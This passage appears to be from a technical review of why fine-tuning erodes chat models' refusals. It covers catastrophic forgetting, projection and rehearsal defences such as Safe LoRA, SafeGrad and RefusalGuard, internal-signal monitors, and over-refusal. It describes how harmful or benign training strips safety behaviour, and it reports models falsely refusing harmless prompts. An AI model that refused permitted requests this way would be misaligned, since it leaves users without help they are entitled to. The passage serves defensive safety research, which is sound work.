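For example, a model with two weights might have a gradient of **g** = (1, −3) for the new task's error and **s** = (1, 1) for the error on refusals. Their dot product is −2 and the squared length of **s** is 2, so **g**′ = (1, −3) + (1, 1) = (2, −2), which is orthogonal to **s**. With a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step lowers the new task's error by about 0.10 and raises the error on refusals by 0.02. The projected step lowers the new task's error by 0.08 and, to a first approximation, leaves the error on refusals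 unchanged.

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) presents a training method based on this idea. After each task, the method stores gradients for a sample of that task's examples, and it makes later updates orthogonal to all of them. It uses gradients of the network's outputs because the gradient of the error almost vanishes on examples the network already gets right.

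In the toy network, the harmful request's error gradient is zero at first, but its output gradient is (1, 0, 1, 0). The harmless request's gradient lies along (1, 1, 0, 0). Removing the component along the harmful request's output gradient leaves the direction (0.5, 1, −0.5, 0). A step of the right length against this direction is the same change that preserved the refusal earlier.

Farajtabar and colleagues trained small networks on five handwritten-digit tasks in a row. The tasks shuffled the pixels in five ways, rotated the digits by up to 40 degrees, or gave the network two digits at a time to tell apart. This was the accuracy on the first task at the end:

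| Method | Shuffled pixels | Rotated digits | Pairs of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.6% | 62.9% | 88.2% |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 79.5% | 75.6% | 98.6% |
| A-GEM, which stores old examples | 85.5% | 72.6% | 92.9% |
| Training on all tasks together | 93.2% | 92.1% | 99.6% |

The stored gradients are accurate only near the weights where the method computed them. Farajtabar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They report that large learning rates weaken the protection and that all the methods fail when tasks differ too much, as with rotations beyond 90 degrees. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that the method resists forgetting if the neural tangent kernel stays constant, and found that changes in the kernel matter in practice.

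### Safe LoRA

In language models, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, applied a projection after fine-tuning had finished. It works in the opposite direction from orthogonal gradient descent. For each layer, they projected the LoRA update Δ*W* *onto* the directions in the alignment update *V*, the chat model's weights minus the base model's:

$$\Delta W \leftarrow V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}\,\Delta W$$

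The method keeps the part of an update that lies along the alignment directions and removes the part at right angles to them, but only in layers where this projection differs greatly from the original update. It is based on the assumption that departing from the alignment directions is what makes a model unsafe.

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no standard refusal to 86.7% of harmful requests. Projection reduced this to 6.7%. It also lowered the average harmfulness grade from 2.25 to 1.09 on a scale from 1 to 5 and raised the score on a general test of chat quality from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. When the model was trained on harmless conversation summaries, projection reduced the share of requests without a refusal from 9.7% to 3.9% without making the summaries worse.

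It is less clear that the choice of directions produced this. For speed, Hsu and colleagues normally used *VV*<sup>⊤</sup>/‖*V*‖, which is not a true projection, because its effect depends on the size of *V*. If *V* is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, the formula multiplies the update's components in those two directions by about 2.8 and 0.3. If *V* is a hundred times smaller, it multiplies them by about 0.028 and 0.003, which almost deletes the update. Some of the benefit may therefore come from undoing the fine-tuning in the selected layers. A control that shrank the same layers' updates equally in all directions would test this.

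The exact projection does not have this problem, and its harmfulness grade after fine-tuning on Alpaca was almost the same (1.06, versus 1.05 in the same test). That result is puzzling too, because the exact formula leaves the update unchanged if *V* is square and no direction is missing from it. The method can therefore work only to the extent that alignment left some directions untouched. The result is also hard to reconcile with the entanglement that Ponkshe and colleagues found, since keeping only alignment's main directions did not make their models selectively safer.

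### SafeGrad

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) projects the gradient during training. At every step, it computes one gradient from the user's data and another from a set of 100 safety examples. If their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the user's gradient. In either case, it then adds the safety gradient to the update, so the method combines projection with rehearsal.

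The safety gradient comes from a KL divergence that measures how far the model's outputs on the safety examples have moved from those of the original model. Before the first step, this divergence and its gradient are both zero, so there is no conflict to remove and the method leaves the first update unaltered. The method can therefore correct damage only after it has begun.

Yi and colleagues report a cosine of 0.02 between the safety gradient and the gradient on the user's data when that data contains nothing harmful. The cosine falls to −0.05 when a quarter of the data is harmful, −0.09 at half, −0.13 at three quarters and −0.16 when all of it is. They conclude that harmless data does not conflict with safety. But their default task was SST2, which involves classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and data with such short answers often does little damage, so the figure may not hold for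 Alpaca. A cosine of 0.02 is also much larger than the 0.001 or so that two random gradients over a million weights would typically have. Because it is positive, the average step on the user's data slightly helped safety.

If harmless data produces no conflict, SafeGrad's projection has little to do in benign fine-tuning. The main experiments do not test this, because at least 5% of the user's data was harmful in all of them. In Gemma-3-4B, with a fifth of the data harmful, the share of unsafe responses was:

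| Defence | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 32.7% |
| Projection, with ordinary training on safety examples | 11.7% |
| Projection, with the KL divergence | 4.4% |

Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed between 93% and 95%. Projection probably helped, but the second and third rows also differ in how much weight the safety examples get at each step. Switching from ordinary training to the KL divergence made a large difference by itself, especially with few examples. With ten examples, the unsafe share was 31.5% for ordinary training and 4.6% for the KL divergence. Isolating the projection's effect would require keeping the KL gradient and switching the projection off.

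### RefusalGuard

*RefusalGuard* protects activations instead of weights, and includes tests on purely harmless data. It starts from the idea that several directions control refusal together. If **b**<sub>1</sub> to **b**<sub>k</sub> are such directions at one layer, at right angles to each other, the *refusal cone* contains every pattern that combines them in non-negative amounts:

$$C = \{\alpha_1\mathbf{b}_1 + \dots + \alpha_k\mathbf{b}_k : \text{every } \alpha_j \ge 0\}$$

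With two directions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them, while the subspace they span is the whole plane.

To measure how far fine-tuning moves this structure, the researchers found the directions again in the fine-tuned model. With the original directions as the columns of *B*<sub>0</sub> and the new ones as the columns of *B*<sub>t</sub>, they defined

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\|B_0^{\top}B_t\|_*$$

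The symbol ‖·‖<sub>*</sub> stands for the sum of a matrix's singular values, which here are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. If one of two directions stays in place and the other turns by 60 degrees, the cosines are 1 and 0.5, and the drift is 0.25. The measure compares only the subspaces, so it does not detect changes in the shape of the cone within them.

The method keeps the model's weights frozen and trains small modules that edit its activations, changing **h** to **h̃**. A penalty discourages edits within the refusal subspace, where *P* is the projection onto it:

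$$E_{\text{total}} = E_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \|P(\tilde{\mathbf{h}} - \mathbf{h})\|^2$$

This penalty is a soft version of orthogonal projection, since training can still move along the protected directions if doing so improves task performance enough. The formula uses the whole subspace, so the cone's restriction to non-negative amounts has no role in training. The penalty applies only to edits made on the new task's examples, so it protects refusals of harmful requests only to the extent that the modules learn edits that avoid the subspace for every input.

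#### Results on harmless and harmful data

In the benign tests, the researchers compared the method with LoRA. The table gives results on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. "Severe" responses received the highest or nearly the highest grade for harmfulness.

| Model and training data | Method | Harmful requests that succeeded | Severe responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | LoRA | 42.0% | 48% | 78.0% |
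| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | RefusalGuard | 5.0% | 28% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | LoRA | 36.0% | 42% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | RefusalGuard | 3.5% | 24% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | LoRA | 35.0% | 42% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | RefusalGuard | 4.0% | 24% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenOrca | LoRA | 37.0% | 44% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenOrca | RefusalGuard | 4.8% | 26% | 80.4% |

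Measured by the success rate, the method prevents nearly all the damage and lowers accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The two safety columns are inconsistent, however. After training on GSM8K, the protected Llama model refused 96.5% of the requests, yet 24% of its responses were severe, so at least a fifth of all the responses must have counted both as refusals and as severely harmful. Measured by severity, the method removes less than half of the harm, which is a clear but much smaller improvement.

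The main experiments trained on ten harmful examples and added two other defences. Circuit Breakers diverts the internal patterns that lead to harmful answers, and RepBend pushes the representations of safe and unsafe behaviour apart.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B: success | Severe | GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B: success | Severe | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 69.0% | 67% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67% | 76.0% |
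| Circuit Breakers | 26.0% | 38% | 67.5% | 23.0% | 34% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 14.5% | 30% | 65.0% | 12.0% | 28% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 1.3% | 23% | 60.4% | 0.9% | 21% | 67.0% |

RefusalGuard is the safest method by both measures and the worst at mathematics. Among the other methods, the safer ones also do worse at mathematics. RefusalGuard's task scores are 9 to 10 points lower than LoRA's, which is a substantial loss, though the researchers call them competitive.

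Comparing LoRA with RefusalGuard cannot isolate the penalty's effect, because LoRA changes weights and RefusalGuard edits activations. Runs with different penalty strengths (λ) do isolate it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 41% without the penalty to 12% at λ = 0.1 and 7% at λ = 0.5, while task performance fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and 74.9%. A moderate penalty therefore provided most of the protection while lowering task performance by less than one point. If refusals and the new task had depended on all the same directions, blocking those directions should have lowered task performance more.

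### When the protected directions move

If the sensitive directions rotate during training, as the curvature theory allows, a fixed projection may no longer block all movement along them. Suppose refusals are at first sensitive to movement along (1, 0), so a defence allows only movement along (0, 1). If training then rotates the sensitive direction to (0.8, 0.6), each allowed step of length 1 moves the model 0.6 along it.

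Several defences measure the directions they protect only once. RefusalGuard takes its refusal subspace from the original model and keeps it fixed throughout training. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) does the same for guard models, which classify requests as safe or harmful. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a constraint on activations with a fixed projection of each weight update, Δ*W* ← Δ*W*Π, where Π keeps only the input directions that harmful prompts barely use. A layer's output for harmful prompts then stays almost the same as long as its inputs for those prompts match those in the original model, but changes in earlier layers can alter these inputs.

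RefusalGuard's drift measurements give some idea of how quickly such a reference goes out of date. In Llama-3.1-8B, drift reached 0.31 after 1,000 steps without the penalty and 0.11 with it, so the penalty helps to keep its own reference valid. But if all the directions turned by the same angle, a drift of 0.11 would mean a cosine of 0.89 and a sine of 0.46, so in the worst case a permitted step could still have nearly half its length along a current refusal direction. A random step in thousands of dimensions would have far less, but fine-tuning steps are not random. The study varied the number of directions, the layer and the strength of the penalty, but not how often it remeasured the directions.

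In the same runs, the researchers also estimated how much of the activation change caused by the task lay in the refusal subspace. Without the penalty, the share, measured by length, was 12% at the start and 46% after 1,000 steps. Four random directions in 4,096 dimensions would capture about 3%. The 12% suggests some overlap from the first step, and the increase suggests that training moved further into the subspace, as the curvature account predicts. However, random directions are too weak a control here, as they were for the reversion direction.

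The obvious fix is to recalculate the reference directions during training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this every few steps, but to protect general abilities during safety training, not refusals afterwards. It describes its updates as only approximately orthogonal, because the directions become outdated between refreshes and the gradients are noisy. SafeGrad recalculates its safety gradient at every step, which requires safety examples throughout training. A developer who has those examples can also use them for rehearsal.

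Even a defence that blocks the right updates may shift the damage to other parts of the model. When Lee and colleagues froze layers of Llama-3.1-8B during harmful fine-tuning, the remaining weight matrices changed more on average than they did without the freeze. Harmful examples train the model directly against refusing, so benign fine-tuning may put less pressure on a defence. But a defence that blocks a few directions leaves thousands of others open, and fine-tuning can still weaken refusals through any of them that affects refusals later in the network.

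## Whether findings from small networks hold for transformers

The network that forgot its addition facts had about 2,600 connections, and Llama-2-7B-Chat has nearly three million times as many weights. Both lose what they learned earlier once the training data no longer includes it. But they differ in so many other ways that a rule found in one may not hold in the other, even if overlap causes the loss in both.

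### How the settings differ

The addition network started from random weights, so it learned everything from addition problems. A chat model learns to refuse after pretraining on trillions of tokens, and many of the weights behind its refusals also store information about language and the world.

The later training differs too. McCloskey and Cohen normally let training change every weight, whereas many fine-tuning studies use LoRA. A weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves them fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

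$$W' = W + BA$$

If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, they hold 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% of the original count. The change can then affect the layer's output along only eight directions, but these are learned during training, and nothing prevents them from overlapping with directions that control refusal. How much LoRA reduces the damage seems to depend on the model. When Turbal and colleagues trained on the selected Alpaca examples, LoRA avoided nearly all the damage in LLaMA but only a little of it in Qwen.

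Forgetting also means something different in the two settings. The addition network gave the same answer every time, and the experimenters read it off the output units. A chat model gives every possible next token a probability and usually picks one at random in proportion. Suppose it has only two possible openings, a refusal and a compliant one, and let *m* be the refusal's score minus the other's. The probability of refusing is

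$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The probability of a refusal is 99.995% when *m* is 10, 95% when *m* is 3 and 50% when *m* is 0. A test that always takes the more probable opening gives the same result when *m* is 3 as when it is 10, but someone who asks the model with an *m* of 3 ten times has a 38% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. A refusal rate therefore depends partly on how the researchers sample the answers, which was not an issue for the small networks studied in 1989.

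### Pretraining and exceptions to the rule

In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington tried something like pretraining by training a network on a large body of items before teaching it the usual two sets of items of the same type. According to French's workshop summary, Hetherington measured forgetting by savings and found that relevant prior knowledge could virtually eliminate the interference. This seems hard to reconcile with language models, which lose refusals during fine-tuning despite having far more pretraining than any network of the 1990s.

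According to the summary, pretraining worked because prior knowledge made the network encode new items more orthogonally, with less overlap. Another possibility is that items from a regular domain follow patterns the network already knows, so learning them leaves little error to correct in the weights that old items use. Either would reduce interference, which by the dot-product rule is the error times the overlap. If an item breaks the pattern, orthogonal codes should still prevent interference from it, but familiarity with the pattern should not.

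*Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013) compared how a neural network learns new items that fit what it has already learned and items that don't. The network, designed by David Rumelhart, had learned facts about two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. McClelland then taught it about one more animal without repeating the old facts. A trout, which swims like other fish, or a cardinal, which flies like other birds, took few presentations and caused little interference. A penguin, which is a bird but swims and cannot fly, took many more presentations and considerably damaged what the network had learned about related animals.

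The network's design helps explain the difference. Every concept has its own input unit, and no other concept uses the connections that leave it. The network can learn about the trout largely by adjusting those connections until the trout's internal pattern resembles that of the other fish. No existing pattern gives the right answers for a penguin, so training must also change connections that the other animals share. McClelland found that the consistent items produced *larger* changes in the connections that mattered for adding them, but a large change to a connection does little harm if old items don't use it.

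A chat model has no dedicated input unit for each request. Harmful and harmless requests use mostly the same words and pass through the same layers, so the model has fewer ways to learn something new without changing what it learned before.

Refusals are also more like the penguin than the trout, because models usually give instructions when asked and decline only as an exception. The comparison is imperfect because McClelland taught the exception last, whereas a chat model learns the exception and then trains on more of the rule. An experiment that copied the chat model's order would teach the network about penguins along with everything else, then continue training on flying birds alone. If the overlap account is right, the network's output for penguins should gradually change to say that they can fly.

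Ordinary pretraining also only partly meets McRae and Hetherington's condition that the earlier items be of the same type as the later ones. Its text contains many instructions and explanations but few examples of an assistant declining to help. *Safety Pretraining* found a benefit from marking harmful text from the start, which fits this reading, but the study also made the refusal examples more varied, which could also explain the benefit.

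The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Hetherington measured how long a network took to relearn, while safety researchers measure how often a model refuses. A pretrained chat model can rarely refuse after fine-tuning and still relearn refusals quickly. The quick recovery of refusals after a few safety examples suggests this, but without a control it does not prove savings.

### Larger networks

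Ratcliff found that adding hidden units did not fix forgetting, and so did McCloskey and Cohen. Kortge found that it did not help enough to fix forgetting when the patterns were similar.

Three decades later, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer trained transformers and ResNets (a common design for image classifiers) on sequences of ordinary tasks for *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2022). Large pretrained models were significantly more resistant to forgetting than models that started from random weights, and the resistance grew steadily with both model size and the amount of pretraining data. The representations of different classes also became more orthogonal as pretrained models grew, as one would expect from the overlap account.

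This need not contradict Ratcliff, whose networks had learned little beforehand, so there was little for extra units to help organise. Size seems to help when a model has enough data to spread its representations out.

It is much less clear that size protects refusals. Hsiung and colleagues' experiment allows a rough check, because they gave base models of different sizes the same kind of safety training before fine-tuning them. Subtracting the share of unsafe responses before fine-tuning from the share afterwards, for the models trained on 5,000 randomly chosen refusals, gives these increases in percentage points:

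| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 34.6 | 42.0 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| SAMSum | 30.0 | 65.0 | 55.7 | 53.0 |

The larger model lost more safety in three of the four comparisons. Two pairs of models are a very small sample, and the same fine-tuning settings may change a large model's behaviour more than a small one's. Still, the comparisons do not show the steady improvement that Dyer and Lewkowycz saw. Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost their safety faster at first when trained on unsafe answers. Cao and colleagues' largest model, with 32 billion weights, also lost refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data.

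The tasks may partly explain the difference. A classifier can learn new kinds of image without mislabeling the old ones, whereas a chat model learns to answer requests that can closely resemble ones it should refuse. It is unclear whether this holds for today's largest commercial models, which are far bigger than the open models in these studies.

### Interleaved learning and the brain

The most influential account of why rehearsal works comes from neuroscience. In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly asked why people don't forget catastrophically if their brains store memories in connections, as neural networks do. They proposed that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly, using sparse patterns that overlap little. It then reactivates these memories repeatedly, so that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer,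 can learn them slowly, mixed in with what it has already stored.

They showed the benefit with the same penguin, in the same kind of network. After 500 epochs on the original facts, they used two methods to teach it that penguins can swim but not fly. In *focused* learning, they trained the network only on the penguin. It learned quickly, but it began to answer that all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, can swim and cannot fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish can do everything the penguin can, while its answers about birds became much worse. In *interleaved* learning, they added the penguin to the full set of facts and trained on all of them. The network learned about the penguin far more slowly, even per presentation of the penguin, but it eventually gave the right answers, and its answers about everything else barely changed.

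#### Why slow learning is not enough

McClelland and colleagues argue that gradual learning is necessary because a network has to find weights that suit a whole set of experiences, not just the latest one. They illustrate this with a simple rule for a connection between two units whose activations are *a*<sub>i</sub> and *a*<sub>j</sub>:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(a_i a_j - w)$$

The weight becomes a running average of the product of the two activations, and a smaller learning rate η gives older examples more influence relative to the latest one. If η is 1, only the latest example counts. If η is 0.5, an example from ten steps ago has 0.1% of the influence of the latest one, and if η is 0.1, it has 35%.

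Slow learning only postpones the loss unless training keeps including the old examples. Without them, the average eventually reflects only the new examples, however small the steps. Qi and colleagues' Llama model also lost refusals despite careful settings.

There is some evidence that brains do this. Groups of neurons in the rat hippocampus that are active together while the animal explores tend to be active together again when it rests or sleeps. Damage to the hippocampus also tends to erase recent memories and spare old ones, as one would expect if the old ones were already stored in the neocortex.

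McClelland's later paper qualifies the theory in response to experiments by Tse and colleagues, in which rats gradually learned where in an arena to dig for six flavours of food. The rats then learned two new places in a single session, and still remembered them after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus about two days later. So the neocortex can learn quickly too, if the new material fits what the animal already knows. In McClelland's simulations with the trout and the cardinal, a simple network behaves in much the same way.

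#### Rehearsal without the old examples

Companies often release a model's weights but not its safety data, so anyone who fine-tunes the model has no original refusals to mix into the new data. Anthony Robins proposed a solution to the equivalent problem in small networks in 1995. His method feeds the network random inputs before the new training starts, records its outputs, and adds these input-output pairs, called *pseudopatterns*, to the training data. The pairs record how the network already behaves, so training on them discourages changes in that behaviour without using any of the old examples.

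For a chat model, the useful part of this idea is that the original model supplies the answers. Random strings of tokens would make poor inputs because they are unlikely to activate the representations that refusals depend on, and ordinary questions would not do much better. But one can give the original model real harmful requests and train the new model to match its responses. SafeGrad does something very similar using KL divergence, and this worked far better than ordinary training on the same few safety examples. Qi and colleagues mixed in refusals that did not come from their own model, which may partly explain why they had limited success.

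### Which refusals to rehearse

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked which safety examples help most. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca and a small number from a pool of 2,483 safety examples. A separate model scored the answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm).

They began by sorting the pool into four types, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the response declined it. The pool turned out to contain some unnecessary refusals, such as a lecture on the illegality of robbery in reply to a request to research the relevant laws. In tests with 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. *Behaviour-aware sampling* uses only this type and draws equally from each category of harm. These are the average harm scores for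 several numbers of added examples, compared with 2.37 when there were none:

| Selection of safety examples | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Balanced across categories | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Balanced, refusals of harmful requests only | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

With 150 examples, less than 1% of the training data, the best selection method in the table halved the harm score. Choosing examples at random achieved much of the same reduction. If the harm score for random selection falls steadily between 150 and 250 examples, about 200 random examples would do as well as 150 chosen by the best method. With 500 or more, the methods are hard to tell apart. On another set of harmful prompts, which included attempts to get around refusals, 20.4% of attacks succeeded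 with 150 examples chosen by the best method, compared with 27.4% with 150 chosen at random.

According to the paper's abstract, harm fell by up to 41% with only 0.05% more data. But the matching result in its tables used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000. That result came from a variant that picked refusals by their similarity to labelled examples of each kind of harm.

Pham and colleagues describe this as preventing forgetting, but their main model seems to have been the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training to forget. If so, the added examples taught it to refuse for the first time. That is useful to developers, but it is not rehearsal in the 1989 sense. The researchers also tested chat models with 50 and 100 added examples, and targeted selection again beat random selection. With 100 examples, the chat version of Llama 3 had a harm score of 0.70 under targeted selection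 and 0.83 under random selection. These runs are better evidence for rehearsal, though they compare two ways of choosing examples rather than comparing rehearsal with no rehearsal.

It is also unclear why plain refusals work best. They may all shift the opening of the answer in the same direction, countering the effect of thousands of compliant answers. Pham and colleagues leave this question open and suggest measuring the gradients.

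### The cost of too many refusals

Adding more safety examples eventually makes a model refuse harmless requests. Pham and colleagues saw such refusals increase noticeably on XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous, while the gains in safety shrank. The addition network did not have this problem, since training it more often on 1+4 did not make it answer 5 to other sums it was also being trained on.

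Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, varied the dose much more widely. They trained a Llama 3.2 base model with a billion weights on sets of 100,000 examples, and changed the share that concerned safety from none to all:

| Share of safety data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
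| False refusals on XSTest | 63% | 74% | 79% | 84% | 86% | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Alignment score | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

False refusals rose from 63% to 84% as the share of safety data went from zero to 40%, dipped a little after 50%, and then climbed to 97%. The rise was steepest over the first 10%, which matters for rehearsal because it normally uses much less safety data than this. Even Pham and colleagues' largest addition made up under 5% of the data, a range that Liu and colleagues did not test.

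The reported refusal rates are somewhat doubtful. It would be odd for a model trained without any safety data to refuse nearly two thirds of harmless prompts, unless the ordinary data also contained many refusals. The paper also defines the measure as the "precision" of rejecting benign prompts, an unusual way to describe a refusal rate. The upward trend is more believable than any single figure. Because each training set was the same size, more safety data also meant fewer examples of helpful answers, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of the two changes caused the refusals.

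Liu and colleagues blame repetition in the safety data. In one dataset, only 4.8% of the two-word sequences in the responses were distinct, compared with 20.5% in ordinary instruction data. The prompts vary, but most responses start with some version of "I'm sorry", so a model can reduce its error by learning to apologize whenever a prompt looks vaguely risky.

Their alignment score measures what happens inside the model. They collected residual-stream activations from all layers, found the main directions along which these vary, and took the cosine between the third direction in each model and the third direction in the model trained without safety data. The score falls as false refusals rise, with a correlation of about −0.94 over the 11 mixtures they tested. But both change with the share of safety data, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

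The researchers then added a term to the training error that depends on how much of the variation in the middle layers lies along a few directions. The model's XSTest score rose from 0.51 to 0.86, where higher means fewer false refusals, and its scores on four safety tests also rose. A model can evidently make fewer false refusals without becoming less safe. The reason for the improvement is less clear, because the paper describes the term as a penalty on concentrated variation, but the formula it gives would reward concentration.

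#### Catastrophic remembering

Noel and Amanda Sharkey described a trade-off of this kind for small networks in 1995. They showed that interference can disappear entirely if the training items all follow a rule the network can learn, and the network has been trained on a representative sample or enough successive sets. New items then cause no forgetting because they follow the rule the network has already learned. However, the network can no longer distinguish items it was trained on from items it wasn't, which they called *catastrophic remembering*.

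Researchers have modeled recognition memory with an encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. They treat a pattern as familiar if the network copies it accurately. A network that learns to copy any input never loses an old pattern, but every new pattern also counts as familiar.

In over-refusal, as in Sharkey and Sharkey's network, a response learned from some inputs spreads to inputs that should not get it, but the lost distinction is different. Their network cannot tell old inputs from new ones. A chat model should treat new harmful requests like the ones in its training data, but it needs to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Lu and colleagues' method of separating those two groups reduced false refusals with little loss of safety. The trade-off that Sharkey and Sharkey found therefore does not have to apply to refusals in the same form, provided the training includes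 enough harmless look-alikes for the model to learn the difference.

### Gradual erosion and sudden failure

The addition network went from perfect recall to none within 15 runs through the new facts. Chat models rarely lose all their refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data, and the losses often build up over many steps. But transformers can also forget suddenly, as Zheng and colleagues showed in an experiment with invented biographies.

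Part of the contrast comes from how refusal is measured. If training lowers the margin between refusing and complying by the same amount at every step, the probability of refusing a given request barely changes for a long time, then falls quickly as the margin nears zero. For example, if the margin starts at 10 and falls by 0.1 per step, the probability is still above 99% after 50 steps, then drops from 95% to 5% between steps 70 and 130. In a test that always takes the most probable answer, the model switches abruptly from refusing to complying at step 100. The refusal rate over hundreds of requests changes more smoothly because different requests start with different margins.

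In 2026, a hobby researcher watched a toy transformer lose a refusal. The model first learned an ordinary ability and the refusal, then trained on an unrelated task, in three runs that differed only by slight numerical noise. The refusal stopped at step 210 in the first run, 2,000 in the second and 300 in the third. The internal margin behaved much more regularly. It started at about 10 in each run and fell smoothly, halving every 40 to 150 steps. In two runs it was still slightly above zero at the end, although the refusal had already failed by the experiment's own test, so the margin did not show exactly when the refusal failed.

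The experiment's main prediction was that a monitor of internal signals would raise an alarm before either behaviour broke down. The prediction failed for the ordinary ability, where accuracy fell below 90% between steps 10 and 20 but the alarm came at step 60, 40 to 50 steps too late. For the refusal, the same alarm came 150, 1,940 and 240 steps before it broke down. The researcher had fixed the alarm thresholds before the final runs, which makes both the failure and the success more credible. However, the researcher noticed the smoothness of the margin only afterwards and had not predicted it.

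One control condition fits the overlap account only in part. When the new task used a completely separate vocabulary, the refusal survived in two of three runs, though its margin still fell by about 36%. That result is consistent with the account, but the ordinary ability collapsed just as fast as before. Evidently, either different words did not guarantee different internal patterns, or something other than similarity caused the damage.

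Three runs of a tiny model with one artificial refusal cannot establish how a commercial chat model behaves. The result is most useful as a warning that a model can still refuse every request it should in a test when it may have lost most of its margin. In Cao and colleagues' chat models, the internal signal also fell before most of the rise in harmful compliance.

### Old findings and new evidence

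The table includes three more findings from small networks that researchers have tried to apply to larger models: savings, the peak at intermediate similarity, and sparse codes.

| Finding | Small-network evidence | Transformer evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training damages old behaviour | The addition network lost every "ones" fact | Harmful compliance rose by 10 points or more in 84 of Cao and colleagues' 138 benign fine-tunes | Holds, but the loss of refusals is usually partial |
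| Relevant pretraining prevents forgetting | McRae and Hetherington virtually eliminated it, measured by savings | Dyer and Lewkowycz found more resistance in pretrained models, yet pretrained chat models lose refusals | Holds for ordinary tasks; ordinary pretraining does not secure refusals |
| Extra units do not help | Ratcliff; Kortge, for similar patterns | Size helped pretrained models on ordinary tasks, but not consistently in Hsiung and colleagues' safety tests | Overturned for ordinary tasks, open for refusals |
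| Rehearsal protects old learning | Overlapping stages preserved 91% of the "ones" facts; interleaving protected facts about other animals | 150 added refusals halved Pham and colleagues' harm score, though probably in a base model | Probably holds; works best with well-chosen examples |
| Learning a general rule blurs distinctions | Sharkey and Sharkey's catastrophic remembering | False refusals rose with the share of safety data in Liu and colleagues' model | A loose analogy, since the lost distinctions differ |
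| Forgetting is abrupt | Recall fell from 100% to 1% in ten runs | Abrupt for some facts and in a toy transformer's refusals; more gradual in chat models | Depends on the measure and the task |
| Forgotten learning leaves savings | Networks relearned the "ones" faster than they learned the "threes" | Huang and colleagues' models relearned faster after longer earlier training | Holds, but the amount left after benign fine-tuning is unknown |
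| Moderately similar tasks do the most damage | Found when spare capacity is large and required outputs match | No direct test on refusals | Untested, and doubtful for benign fine-tuning |
| Sparse codes reduce forgetting | Helped with eleven associations, did harm on a larger problem | Sparse memory updates preserved factual knowledge | Promising for facts, untested on refusals |
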